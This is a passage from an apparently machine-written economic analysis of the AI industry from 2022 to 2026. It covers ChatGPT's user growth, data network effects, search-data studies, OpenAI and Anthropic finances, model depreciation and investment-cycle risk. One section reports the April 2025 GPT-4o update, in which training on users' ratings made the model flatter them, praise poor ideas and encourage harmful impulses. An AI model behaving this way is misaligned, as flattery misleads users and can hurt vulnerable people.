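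Nagle and Yue estimate that customers would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 if they had replaced closed models with open ones wherever the open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Average prices would have fallen by more than 70 percent. The saving depends on customers using the same number of tokens as before. At an elasticity of 1, a 70 percent price cut would lead them to use 3.3 times as many tokens, and their total spending would stay the same.

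## ChatGPT from 2022 to 2026: how users arrive and whether their use improves the product

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing or a fixed monthly subscription, so they never see the price of a token. Weekly users grew about sixfold between August 2024 and November 2026. If existing users attract new ones, or if OpenAI learns enough from their conversations to improve the product, part of this growth results from earlier growth.

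### The number of users

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It reached 100 million users in a couple of months, a record for an online service at the time, according to the International Center for Law & Economics article *From Data Myths to Data Reality*. eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* reports about 200 million weekly users in August 2024, and ITdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users* reports 700 million a year later. Ammon News reports 800 million for October 2025, and Malik (2026), in *ChatGPT reaches 900M weekly active users*, reports 900 million for late February 2026.

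Growth had slowed by then. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was still just short of that in late July 2026, according to Palazzolo and Woo's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*. Growth then picked up sharply. On 2 November, an OpenAI executive put the number at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

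Facebook took much longer than ChatGPT to reach a billion users. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* gives six years and The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives eight and a half, probably because the first counts from 2006, when Facebook opened to everyone, and the second from 2004, when it opened to students. People join Facebook because their friends are there. ChatGPT grew faster without this advantage, since it works just as well for someone who knows no other user.

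### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a simple model of how a new product spreads:

$$\text{new users}=\left(p+q\,\frac{N}{M}\right)(M-N)$$

N is the number of people already using the product, and M is the number who ever will. The coefficient p sets how fast people join on their own, and q sets how fast they join by imitating existing users. With p at 0.01, q at 0.5 and M at 1,000, a product with 100 users gains 54 in the next period. It gains 130 when it has 500 users, but only 46 when it has 900, because few people are left to join. The total number of users therefore follows an S-shaped curve.

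A version of the model with imitation alone fits ChatGPT's growth well until July 2026. The curve in the table uses an imitation coefficient, q, of 0.18 a month and a ceiling of 1.05 billion users, chosen to match the figures for August 2024, August 2025 and February 2026.

| Date | Reported weekly users | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 200 million | 200 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million | 700 million |
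| October 2025 | 800 million | 780 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 900 million |
| July 2026 | nearly 1 billion | 980 million |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.02 billion |

In October, ChatGPT had 150 million more users than the ceiling it had reasonably appeared to be nearing in July. In the Bass model, growth peaks once and then slows permanently, so a second surge means that something outside the model changed. Possible causes include better AI models, the start of the school year and wider free access.

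Even a perfect fit would not show that users imitate one another. Imagine three markets in which only one thing drives growth. In one, people join through word of mouth, with a q of 1.39 a year. In another, nobody influences anybody, but the price halves every year and people differ in what they are willing to pay. If half of them would pay at least $10 and the share willing to pay a price P is

$$\frac{1}{1+(P/10)^2}$$

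then the number of users follows the same curve. In the last market, the product is free and its quality rises by one point a year, while people differ in the quality they need.

| Year | Price in the price market | Quality in the quality market | Share using the product in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 1 | 6 percent |
| 2 | $20 | 2 | 20 percent |
| 3 | $10 | 3 | 50 percent |
| 4 | $5 | 4 | 80 percent |
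| 5 | $2.50 | 5 | 94 percent |

Fitting the Bass model would show strong imitation in all three markets. They differ only in what happens when the cause of growth stops. If the price stayed at $10 after the third year, growth in the price market would end at 50 percent, while growth from word of mouth would continue. ChatGPT's growth can't be tested this way because OpenAI kept improving its models and letting people do more for free while word of mouth spread.

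### What other users add

Word of mouth isn't itself a network effect, because a colleague who recommends ChatGPT tells you about the product without making it more useful. ChatGPT would write you the same email even if everyone else stopped using it tomorrow.

ChatGPT has some direct network effects. People can share conversations, and a team that agrees on one chatbot can exchange prompts and files more easily. Workplace norms probably matter more. In a survey of Danish workers in jobs exposed to AI, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that 83 percent used chatbots if their employer encouraged it, compared with 47 percent otherwise. Employers may encourage chatbots mainly where they are most useful, so the difference may overstate the effect of encouragement. The figures also cover chatbots in general, and a firm that makes chatbots normal for its staff helps Gemini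 and Claude as well as ChatGPT.

Outside developers could give ChatGPT an indirect network effect, as they do for Nvidia's CUDA. In January 2024 OpenAI opened a store for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular task. In a talk two days later, *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) suggested that the store might give OpenAI a traditional network effect in addition to what it learns from data. But many custom GPTs are little more than written instructions and a few files, so their makers can rebuild them elsewhere in an afternoon, whereas porting a CUDA program can take months.

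Memory ties a user to a product regardless of what other people do. A chatbot that has stored details about someone's job, family and writing style gives better answers than a rival that starts with none, and the gap widens with use. This creates a switching cost, which can keep existing users but gives new ones no reason to join. The switching cost may be small, since a user can ask the chatbot to write out what it has stored and paste the result into a competing product.

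### How data feedback works in theory

The most commonly cited way users could improve ChatGPT is by supplying data. eWEEK describes a loop in which more users bring more data, which makes models smarter, which brings more users, but it gives no measurements. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that the product improves "as usage scales" and listed faster responses, reliability, safety and consistency. Most of these improvements could come from spending more on computers and engineers, and without that spending, more users would make responses slower.

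In *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) distinguish two kinds of learning from customer data. In across-user learning, a firm uses one customer's data to improve the product for everyone, as when Google Maps uses data from all drivers to estimate traffic. In within-user learning, the data improves the product only for the customer who supplied it, as with a chatbot's memory.

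In the version of the model that Hagiu and Wright (2020) set out in their working paper of the same name, an incumbent and an entrant compete over many periods. All customers are alike, so one firm wins them all in each period and learns from them. The contest comes down to comparing one number for each firm i:

$$V_i=s_i+(1-\delta)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\delta^{\,j} f_i(N_i+j)$$

Here s is the product's quality without any customer data, N is the number of periods in which the firm has already served the market, and the learning function f is the value that this much data adds. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to next period relative to this one. V is the average quality a firm would offer if it won every period from now on, with distant periods counting for less. The firm with the higher V wins every period, because it can afford to charge less now in return for what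 it will learn.

The value of a head start depends on the shape of f. Suppose the incumbent has served the market for five periods, the entrant has no data, δ is 0.9, and each useful period of data adds 2 points of quality.

| Learning function | Incumbent's data advantage today | Extra quality the entrant needs to win |
|---|---|---|
| Learning stops after 5 periods | 10 points | 2.6 points |
| Learning continues for 50 periods | 10 points | 9.9 points |
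| Data is useless for 10 periods, then useful for 5 | 0 points | 1.8 points |

The incumbent has the same lead today in the first two rows, but that lead is worth almost four times as much if learning continues. If learning stops early, the entrant will soon catch up, and can attract customers with low prices until then. The entrant could even win with no advantage in quality if it learned more from the same data. In the first row, gaining 3 points a period instead of 2 would give it a V of about 11, compared with 10 for the incumbent.

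These results depend on the entrant's ability to charge less. If both products must be free, customers who lose nothing by switching choose the better one today, and the entrant in the first row needs all 10 points. Chatbots are close to this case, although a company can still compete for free users with higher usage limits or better models.

When learning is within-user, the same firm wins but earns less. Customers know that rivals will find it harder to win them over later, so they demand a better deal before they commit. When a product learns both within and across users, a true network effect can appear even if the product is free. People want to pick one chatbot and stay with it because of its memory, so they also care which one others will choose and help to improve.

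Expectations can then give the favoured company limited protection. In the case Hagiu and Wright work out, where both firms start without data, this protection is never worth more than the weaker of the two kinds of learning. If memory is worth 10 points and data from other users is worth 1, a rival that is 1 point better can still win. Memory alone therefore doesn't turn ChatGPT's size into an advantage.

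In a later article for policymakers, Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, give four reasons why data feedback is usually weaker than an ordinary network effect:

- A rival can buy data or write a better algorithm, whereas it can't buy someone's friends.
- Learning often runs out after relatively few customers. In speech recognition, public datasets and better AI have removed most of the value of private customer data.
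- Users rarely think about how other people's data will improve a product, so expectations protect the leader less.
- The firm has to keep paying to collect, clean and use the data, while a marketplace gains value from each new member with little extra work.

All four seem to apply to chatbots. *From Data Myths to Data Reality* adds that Google and Meta had far more user data than OpenAI in 2022, and Meta had arguably the world's largest collection of real chats, yet OpenAI made the first hugely popular chatbot. User data was evidently not necessary for entering the market, though it may still matter for staying ahead.

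### When data loses its value

Old conversations may become less useful as people ask about new events and start using chatbots for new tasks. Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel (2026), in *When does quality beat data?*, built a model in which data loses part of its value each period. Both products are free and users have different tastes, so two platforms can share the market. The entrant has better basic quality, and the incumbent has a stock of data. The entrant gains market share over time if β, the value of data to users, is below a threshold:

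$$\bar\beta=\frac{v-1}{D_0}+\theta(1-\gamma)$$

Here v − 1 is the entrant's lead in quality, D₀ is the incumbent's initial data, θ measures how different the platforms are, and γ is the share of data's value that survives each period. With one set of values from the paper (v = 1.1, D₀ = 0.5, θ = 1 and γ = 0.5), the threshold is 0.7. The entrant's share of users develops very differently above and below this threshold.

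| Period | β = 0.65 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 percent | 33 percent |
| 2 | 44 percent | 25 percent |
| 3 | 49 percent | 10 percent |
| 4 | 56 percent | 0 percent |
| 5 | 66 percent | 0 percent |

At a β of 0.65, the incumbent starts with most of the users and still loses, so a majority today doesn't guarantee one later. Faster ageing of data weakens the incumbent's position. If only 30 percent of data's value survived each period, the threshold would rise to 0.9 and the entrant would win in both columns. If 80 percent survived, the threshold would fall to 0.4 and the incumbent would win in both.

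The model assumes that each person uses one platform at a time, which makes the outcome more extreme than if people used several. Nobody has measured β or γ for chatbots. The closest measurements come from web search, where companies have learned from users' clicks for decades.

### Returns to user data in web search

In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same queries using between 0.1 and 100 percent of its data on past searches. People rated a sample of the results without knowing where they came from. For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20 percent of the data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. For rare queries, which made up 74 percent of searches, quality was much lower and was still rising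 when Cliqz used all its data.

The experiment probably understates the value of data, because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts. But it measures returns for a very small company, where each additional search is worth most. It can't show whether more data would have brought Cliqz up to Google's level.

Bing is a better guide to returns at a large scale. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) followed almost 44,000 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. Each doubling of data raised the click rate by about the same small amount. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, a relative increase of about 5.5 percent. If Google had only twice as much data as Bing, this increase would imply a coupling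 strength of less than 0.08. Google has far more, so the true figure must be lower.

The next link, from better results to more users, also looks weak. When Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, Bing's market share among them fell by 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in an experiment of that size. Their model, which combines both links, predicts that Google's share would be 88.9 percent if Bing had all of Google's click data. They call this part of their study speculative because it rests on new search terms and strong assumptions.

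The two studies agree more than they first appear to. If each doubling of data improves search results by the same amount, a company with little data needs far fewer extra searches than a large one to get the same gain. With over a billion weekly users, OpenAI is surely closer to Bing's position than to Cliqz's.

User data could help chatbots either more or less than it helps search engines. Almost every long prompt is a rare query, which suggests that more data would keep helping. However, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text and can answer questions that no user has asked before. Chatbot use is also harder to interpret, because a search engine can use a click directly to decide which page to move up, while a chatbot user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up.

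### What chatbot makers learn from users

OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but doesn't train on business customers' data by default. In 2025 Anthropic also began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats. Hagiu notes that a model customised for one business can improve with use without those improvements reaching the general model. Business customers, who pay the most, may therefore contribute least to improving the product for other users.

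Coding tools get clearer signals, because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. In September 2025 the maker of Cursor, an AI code editor, described how it retrained its autocomplete model on these choices, releasing new versions to users throughout the day. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. This is good evidence that user data can improve a product quickly, but it doesn't show how much a company with twice as many users would gain.

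User data can also make a product worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users, praising poor ideas and encouraging harmful impulses. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

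OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. The update did well in automated evaluations, and the users who tried it in a small test seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

The ratings made the model produce answers that people rate highly, as intended, but people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. More users would not have solved this, because additional ratings measure what users like more precisely but are no better at measuring whether an answer is right. Hagiu and Wright assume that more data never makes a product worse. For chatbots, that holds only if the company can tell useful feedback from misleading feedback, which takes skilled staff and careful testing.

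### Gemini, Claude and the cost of leaving

Google closed most of the gap in users between its chatbot and ChatGPT from 2023 to 2026, even though ChatGPT had three years of extra conversations to learn from. This suggests that data feedback did not give ChatGPT a decisive lead. In April 2023 ChatGPT had 206.7 million visitors, more than ten times as many as Google's Bard, which later became Gemini. By July 2026 Gemini had 950 million monthly users, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. ChatGPT was still ahead, because it had nearly a billion weekly users and its monthly count would be higher.

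Much of Gemini's growth may come from exposure rather than quality, because Google can put it in front of everyone who uses its search engine. Allcott and colleagues found that exposure matters a great deal in web search. When they asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2 percent switched to Bing. When they offered people $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent accepted, and a third of those kept it afterwards without further payment. Most of the people who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

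Inattention also kept people on the search engine they already had. Another group received $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Two months later, 46 percent of those who had switched were still using it, and many said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered. A large user base can therefore be stable without a network effect or better data, and may shrink quickly once people try something else.

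PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT's growth slowed in the autumn of 2025, after a backlash against its new GPT-5 model and as competition increased. This suggests that some users respond to changes in quality, though the effect of the backlash is hard to separate from that of competition. The evidence that people moved to Claude is weaker. Halaburda and colleagues cite figures from a marketing firm in which ChatGPT and Gemini lost about 5 percent in market share during 2025, while smaller chatbots such as Claude and Perplexity gained. But ChatGPT's user count rose strongly that year, so its falling share may not mean that people left.

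User totals also don't show whether people are switching products or using more than one (multi-homing). Someone who starts using Gemini for searches and keeps ChatGPT for writing adds one user to Gemini's total and takes none from ChatGPT's. If many people do this, both companies can keep gaining users while each sees a smaller part of what its users do, which would weaken both data feedback and memory.

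Subscriptions are a better sign of commitment than weekly visits. In February 2026 ChatGPT had 50 million personal subscribers and 9 million paying business users. By December it had more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Even if the later figure includes business users, the number of paying users rose by about 70 percent while weekly users rose by a third. Memory may have made long-standing users more willing to pay, but better models would have the same effect.

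## OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023: how revenue and investment become computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from subscriptions and business contracts, but in 2025 each earned less than half of what it cost to run the company. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue almost covered its costs, while OpenAI still depended heavily on investors. Both had promised to buy far more computing power than their sales at the time could pay for.

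### Revenue since 2023

AI companies usually quote annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. InterCapital, an investment company, puts Anthropic's at about $87 million in January 2024, and the research company Sacra puts it at $80 billion in October 2026. OpenAI started with much higher revenue. It was earning $2 billion a month by spring 2026, according to SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*.

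| Date | OpenAI, annualised | Anthropic, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2023 | $2 billion | $0.09 billion |
| End of 2025 | more than $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Spring 2026 | $24 billion | $30 billion |
| Summer 2026 | more than $40 billion | $65 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | $50 billion | $80 billion |

Some of Anthropic's growth came at OpenAI's expense, so the two companies' combined revenue is a better guide to demand. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026.

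The two columns are not fully comparable. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, many outlets, including Axios, gave OpenAI's revenue as $70 billion in September because investors had received a figure calculated by Anthropic's method. By that method, Anthropic's lead in the autumn was about $10 billion instead of $30 billion.

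### How much of the spending revenue covers

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) puts OpenAI's revenue that year at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, so revenue covered 38 percent of costs. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of more than $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), so its revenue covered at most 36 percent of its costs.

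OpenAI's share for 2026 has to be an estimate. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion for computing in 2025 and the same amount for everything else. If the other costs double or triple, total costs in 2026 will be between $85 billion and $100 billion. OpenAI expects annualised revenue of $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026). If annualised revenue rose to that level from about $20 billion in January, OpenAI would take in about $40 billion over the year.

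| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | 38 percent |
| OpenAI, 2026 (estimate) | $40 billion | $85 to $100 billion | 40 to 47 percent |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | more than $12.6 billion | at most 36 percent |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97 percent |

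Investors did not have to cover the whole gap with cash, because operating costs include shares that the companies give to employees. Anthropic's third-quarter costs also included about $2 billion of charges for matching donations. Excluding the shares and these charges, it had a profit margin of 15 percent. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of 2026, so customers were already paying for its day-to-day running.

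Net losses are a poor guide to this question. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. It lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because investors held notes convertible into Anthropic shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss even though no cash changes hands.

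Anthropic's finances improved because revenue grew faster than the cost of computing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, however, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If that figure counts the same costs as Tully's, revenue per dollar of computing fell to about $1.70.

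### Funding and commitments

Both companies raised much more money in 2026 than they received in revenue. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the spring at a valuation of $852 billion, and reportedly another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. Its initial public offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Together, these two sums were more than four times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year.

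This money backs computing contracts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's total at $750 billion. Anthropic's prospectus lists $630 billion, and the company must pay 70 percent of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic would need 11 years to spend $441 billion, so it must expect to spend much more each year. Its cash and the money from the share sale come to about $200 billion, so more than half of the $441 billion has to come from future customers or investors.

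### When confidence pays for chips

If investors pay for part of the computing, the link from revenue to chips depends on how they react to sales. Let s be the share of spending that revenue covers, and let η be the percentage by which investors raise their contribution when revenue rises by 1 percent. The coupling strength from revenue to spending is then

$$\varepsilon = s+(1-s)\,\eta$$

With OpenAI's 2025 share of 0.38, the strength of the link is 0.38 if investors ignore revenue and 1 if they respond in proportion. It is 1.62 if they take strong sales as a sign of even stronger sales to come and raise their contribution by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in revenue. The link could therefore be weak or very strong depending on how investors respond, and nobody has measured that response, η, for AI companies.

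Investors' confidence can also change while sales stay the same. If investors had halved their contribution in 2025, OpenAI would have had to cut spending by 31 percent. A company whose revenue covers 97 percent of its costs would have to cut spending by only 1.5 percent, though it might still be unable to pay for capacity ordered for later years.

OpenAI's valuation was about 36 times its annualised revenue in spring 2026 and 25 times in the autumn, so investors paid less for each dollar of sales. Demand for Anthropic's shares, however, exceeded the company's plans. Under the terms in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, the sale could have raised at most $74 billion, but it raised 10 percent more than that.

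### Train once, deploy many

A company can train a model once and then run as many copies as it has chips for, which is one reason to expect a good return on computing power. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling computing power can more than double output.

The argument rests on two assumptions. With a given model, twice as much computing for inference (I) allows twice as many copies and so doubles output. Companies can also trade training compute (T) against inference. A better-trained model needs less computing for the same work, for example because it finds an answer in fewer attempts. If multiplying training compute by x reduces the inference needed by a factor of x to the power c, then

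$$\text{output}\propto I\,T^{c}$$

Suppose a company has 200 chips. It uses 100 for training and 100 for running a model that completes 1,000 tasks a day. It then buys 200 more and divides them the same way.

| Value of c | Twice as many copies, same model | Twice as many copies of a better-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
| 0.5 | 2,000 tasks | 2,830 tasks |
| 1 | 2,000 tasks | 4,000 tasks |

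Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. The trade-off usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, and every task needs some minimum amount of computing, however well trained the model is. Increasing returns can therefore last for a number of doublings but not forever.

But revenue would probably grow much less than output. At a price elasticity of 1.1, close to the short-run estimate for tokens, selling four times as many tasks requires a price cut of about 72 percent, so revenue rises by only 13 percent while the company's computing costs double. Revenue would double only at an elasticity of 2, or if the better model could do valuable work that the old one could not. Increasing returns in production are therefore a much stronger reason to expect rapid growth in AI output than to expect rapid growth in the profits that would pay for more chips.

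### How fast a model loses its market

A trained model doesn't wear out, but it loses value as competitors release better ones. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how much this costs the owner of an unchanged model. They reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of its web pages, by multiplying each model's tokens by its list price. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers.

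They followed 62 frontier versions, meaning those in the top tenth for capability when they first appeared. They started tracking each version four weeks after launch to give customers time to adopt it. The median version lost half its share of revenue in 12 weeks and three quarters in 20. After a year it had about 4 percent of its initial share.

A version can lose market share without losing much revenue if the market is growing. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than at the start. But OpenRouter has grown unusually fast. If the market had grown only as fast as the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, that version's revenue would have fallen by between 67 and 78 percent.

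Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the lost share to newer models from other companies. The developer's own newer models account for between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers move from one version to the next by the same company. Price cuts on older models had almost no effect. To separate these causes, the researchers assumed that the appeal of models more than 26 weeks old no longer changed, and used those models as a baseline. When the baseline is models at least a year old, the portion attributed to rivals falls to 53 percent, so competition looks like the main cause, but the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

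The speed of decay varies by task. In programming, a frontier model loses half of its share in nine weeks. In role-play it takes 29 weeks, and in translation there was no measurable decay. Zhang and colleagues explain most of the variation with a simple formula:

$$\text{decay rate}=\theta\,(1-m)\,g$$

Here m is the model's market share, g is the yearly growth in the capability of the models people use, and θ measures how much customers care about capability. For programming, θ is 3.0, g is 1.04 and m is about 0.03, which gives a predicted decay rate of 3.1 a year and a half-life of 12 weeks. The measured half-life was nine weeks, but across twelve kinds of use the predictions were right on average. In trivia, where customers care much less about capability, models lost share far more slowly.

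Because switching is easy on OpenRouter, these rates are probably too high for large companies that have built a model into their systems. They also don't cover ChatGPT subscribers, whom OpenAI can move to a new model itself.

### Why companies have to keep reinvesting

Developers have little time to earn back the cost of a model because its commercial life is short. Zhang and colleagues estimate that in a market that isn't growing, a frontier version earns over its lifetime about five months of sales at the rate it reaches a month after launch. If the market grows as fast as the large developers' revenue and the profit margin before development costs is 60 percent, a model that cost $1 billion to develop must reach annualised sales of $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion within a month of launch to earn back that cost.

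Most spending on new versions therefore replaces what competitors have made obsolete. If spending on versions grows at a continuous rate g and their value decays at a rate δ, the part that adds to the company's stock of valuable models is

$$\frac{g}{g+\delta}$$

At a decay rate of 3.2 a year, and with spending growing between 1.6-fold and 2.7-fold a year, only 14 to 24 percent of the spending is a net addition. But development also produces data, methods and trained staff that help with the next model. Zhang and colleagues find that a developer's lead in capability fades at a rate of 0.5 to 0.7 a year. At a rate of 0.6, and with spending growing 2.7-fold a year, more than 60 percent of the spending on such lasting abilities would be a net addition. No company discloses how much of its budget goes to them.

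Competition gives each company a strong reason to spend revenue on computing power, because a company that stops improving soon loses its customers. The return on this spending is smaller for the industry as a whole than it looks to any one company. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than an otherwise identical one would have about 15 times the market share. If every company improved by the same amount, none would gain share, and total revenue would rise only as far as customers found more use for AI.

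### Construction, power and suppliers' money

A company can raise money in weeks but needs about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre. Running constantly, such a site uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly as much as 800,000 American homes. Finding that much power can take longer than construction, and residents who object to the site's use of land, water and electricity can delay the project further.

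Long delays between ordering computing capacity and receiving it magnify forecasting errors. A company that expects its need for computing to triple each year has to order enough to have nine times its present capacity in two years. If the need only doubles each year, the company will need four times its present capacity and will have more than twice what it can use. If the need quadruples each year, the company will have little more than half of what it could sell.

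In 2026 computing capacity fell short of demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. During such a shortage, extra revenue may raise the price of computing before it increases the supply.

Suppliers also help pay for their customers' orders. In April 2026 Amazon, which sells computing power to Anthropic, committed to investing up to $25 billion more in the company, including $5 billion immediately. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, which is also one of its largest shareholders. If a supplier invests $5 billion and the AI company spends it on the supplier's computing power, the supplier's sales rise by $5 billion without any payment from an outside customer. The arrangement may make sense for both companies, since the supplier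 shares the risk of a data centre that it wants to fill. But it makes sales of computing power a less reliable sign of demand for AI, and a fall in AI revenue would hurt the supplier as both a seller and an investor.

Hutcheson (2026) examined Anthropic's plans in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* and concluded that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. The record share sale a few months into those plans supports this conclusion but doesn't show how long finance can keep growing.

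### How long investment can outgrow the economy

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that a further acceleration in computing would require dramatic economic changes. Even the present pace can't last for many years unless the economy itself speeds up. Sales of AI computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and a dollar buys about 49 percent more of it each year, so spending has to grow by

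$$\frac{2.5}{1.49}\approx 1.68$$

or 68 percent a year. World output is roughly $120 trillion. Starting from $1 trillion, AI investment growing at this rate would reach a tenth of today's world output in just under five years and exceed all of it in about nine.

Growth in computing would slow long before then, but it would not stop. If spending rose only as fast as an economy growing by 3 percent a year, better chips would still increase the computing sold by about 53 percent a year. Investors can therefore finance rapid growth for several years, but anyone who extends the growth rates of 2023 to 2026 much further is assuming that AI will greatly enlarge the economy.

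### Lasting expansion or investment cycle

The best evidence for a lasting expansion is that customers are paying. By the time of Anthropic's prospectus, 11,900 businesses were each paying it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Its revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144 percent in the second quarter but still equivalent to almost fivefold growth a year. Computing power was scarce, so the companies had no trouble using what they had bought.

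Shortages and fast growth are also what one would expect in the upward half of an investment cycle. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a mathematical model of how such a cycle could arise without any outside shock. An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest collapse, as they did in the 1980s after expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) disappointed their buyers. In the model, supply x, demand y and investment z change over time as follows:

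$$\dot x=bz-dx,\qquad \dot y=ry\left(1-\frac{y}{u}\right)-\alpha xy,\qquad \dot z=\alpha xy-cz$$

Sales, αxy, attract investment, which adds to supply. The extra supply satisfies demand faster than demand can recover, so sales and investment fall. Supply then shrinks, demand recovers towards the market's capacity u, and the cycle repeats. The outcome depends on α, the rate at which supply meets demand and sales attract investment. With the values Roman and Bertolotti chose, the product never takes off if α is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles down after an initial boom, and above 0.005 it swings up and down indefinitely.

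They then linked ten technologies in a network, so that demand for one enlarges the market for related ones. The linked markets were much less stable. At an α of only 0.001, a fivefold increase in the strength of the links turned a steady market into one with irregular booms and busts. Two simulations that began almost identically soon diverged. Later booms tended to be larger, and demand eventually collapsed to zero. Instability set in sooner when a few technologies had most of the links. This plausibly describes the AI industry, which depends on a handful of chipmakers, cloud companies and developers.

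The model shows that heavy investment can produce a cycle, but it doesn't establish whether AI is in one. Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameters to illustrate typical behaviour and did not fit them to the AI industry. Their main comparison with data is that the model's output looks similar to sales of NFTs, digital collectibles with little practical use. The model also assumes that supply can satisfy demand for a while, whereas a company that automates one task with AI may want to automate more. The advice to spread knowledge more widely between technologies fits poorly with the finding that stronger links can themselves cause instability.

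The contracts show more concretely how a downturn would affect the two companies. Suppose Anthropic has to pay its $441 billion evenly over six years, or about $74 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing at $80 billion, these payments would take 92 percent of it and leave little for staff or other costs. If revenue fell by half, the payments would exceed it by $34 billion a year, which $200 billion in cash could cover for about six years. OpenAI's $750 billion, spread over the same period, would cost $125 billion a year, two and a half times its annualised revenue in the autumn of 2026. Unless OpenAI can cancel or postpone much of that spending, it needs sales to keep growing quickly or investors to keep expecting that growth.

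## Two 2026 calibrations of the whole loop

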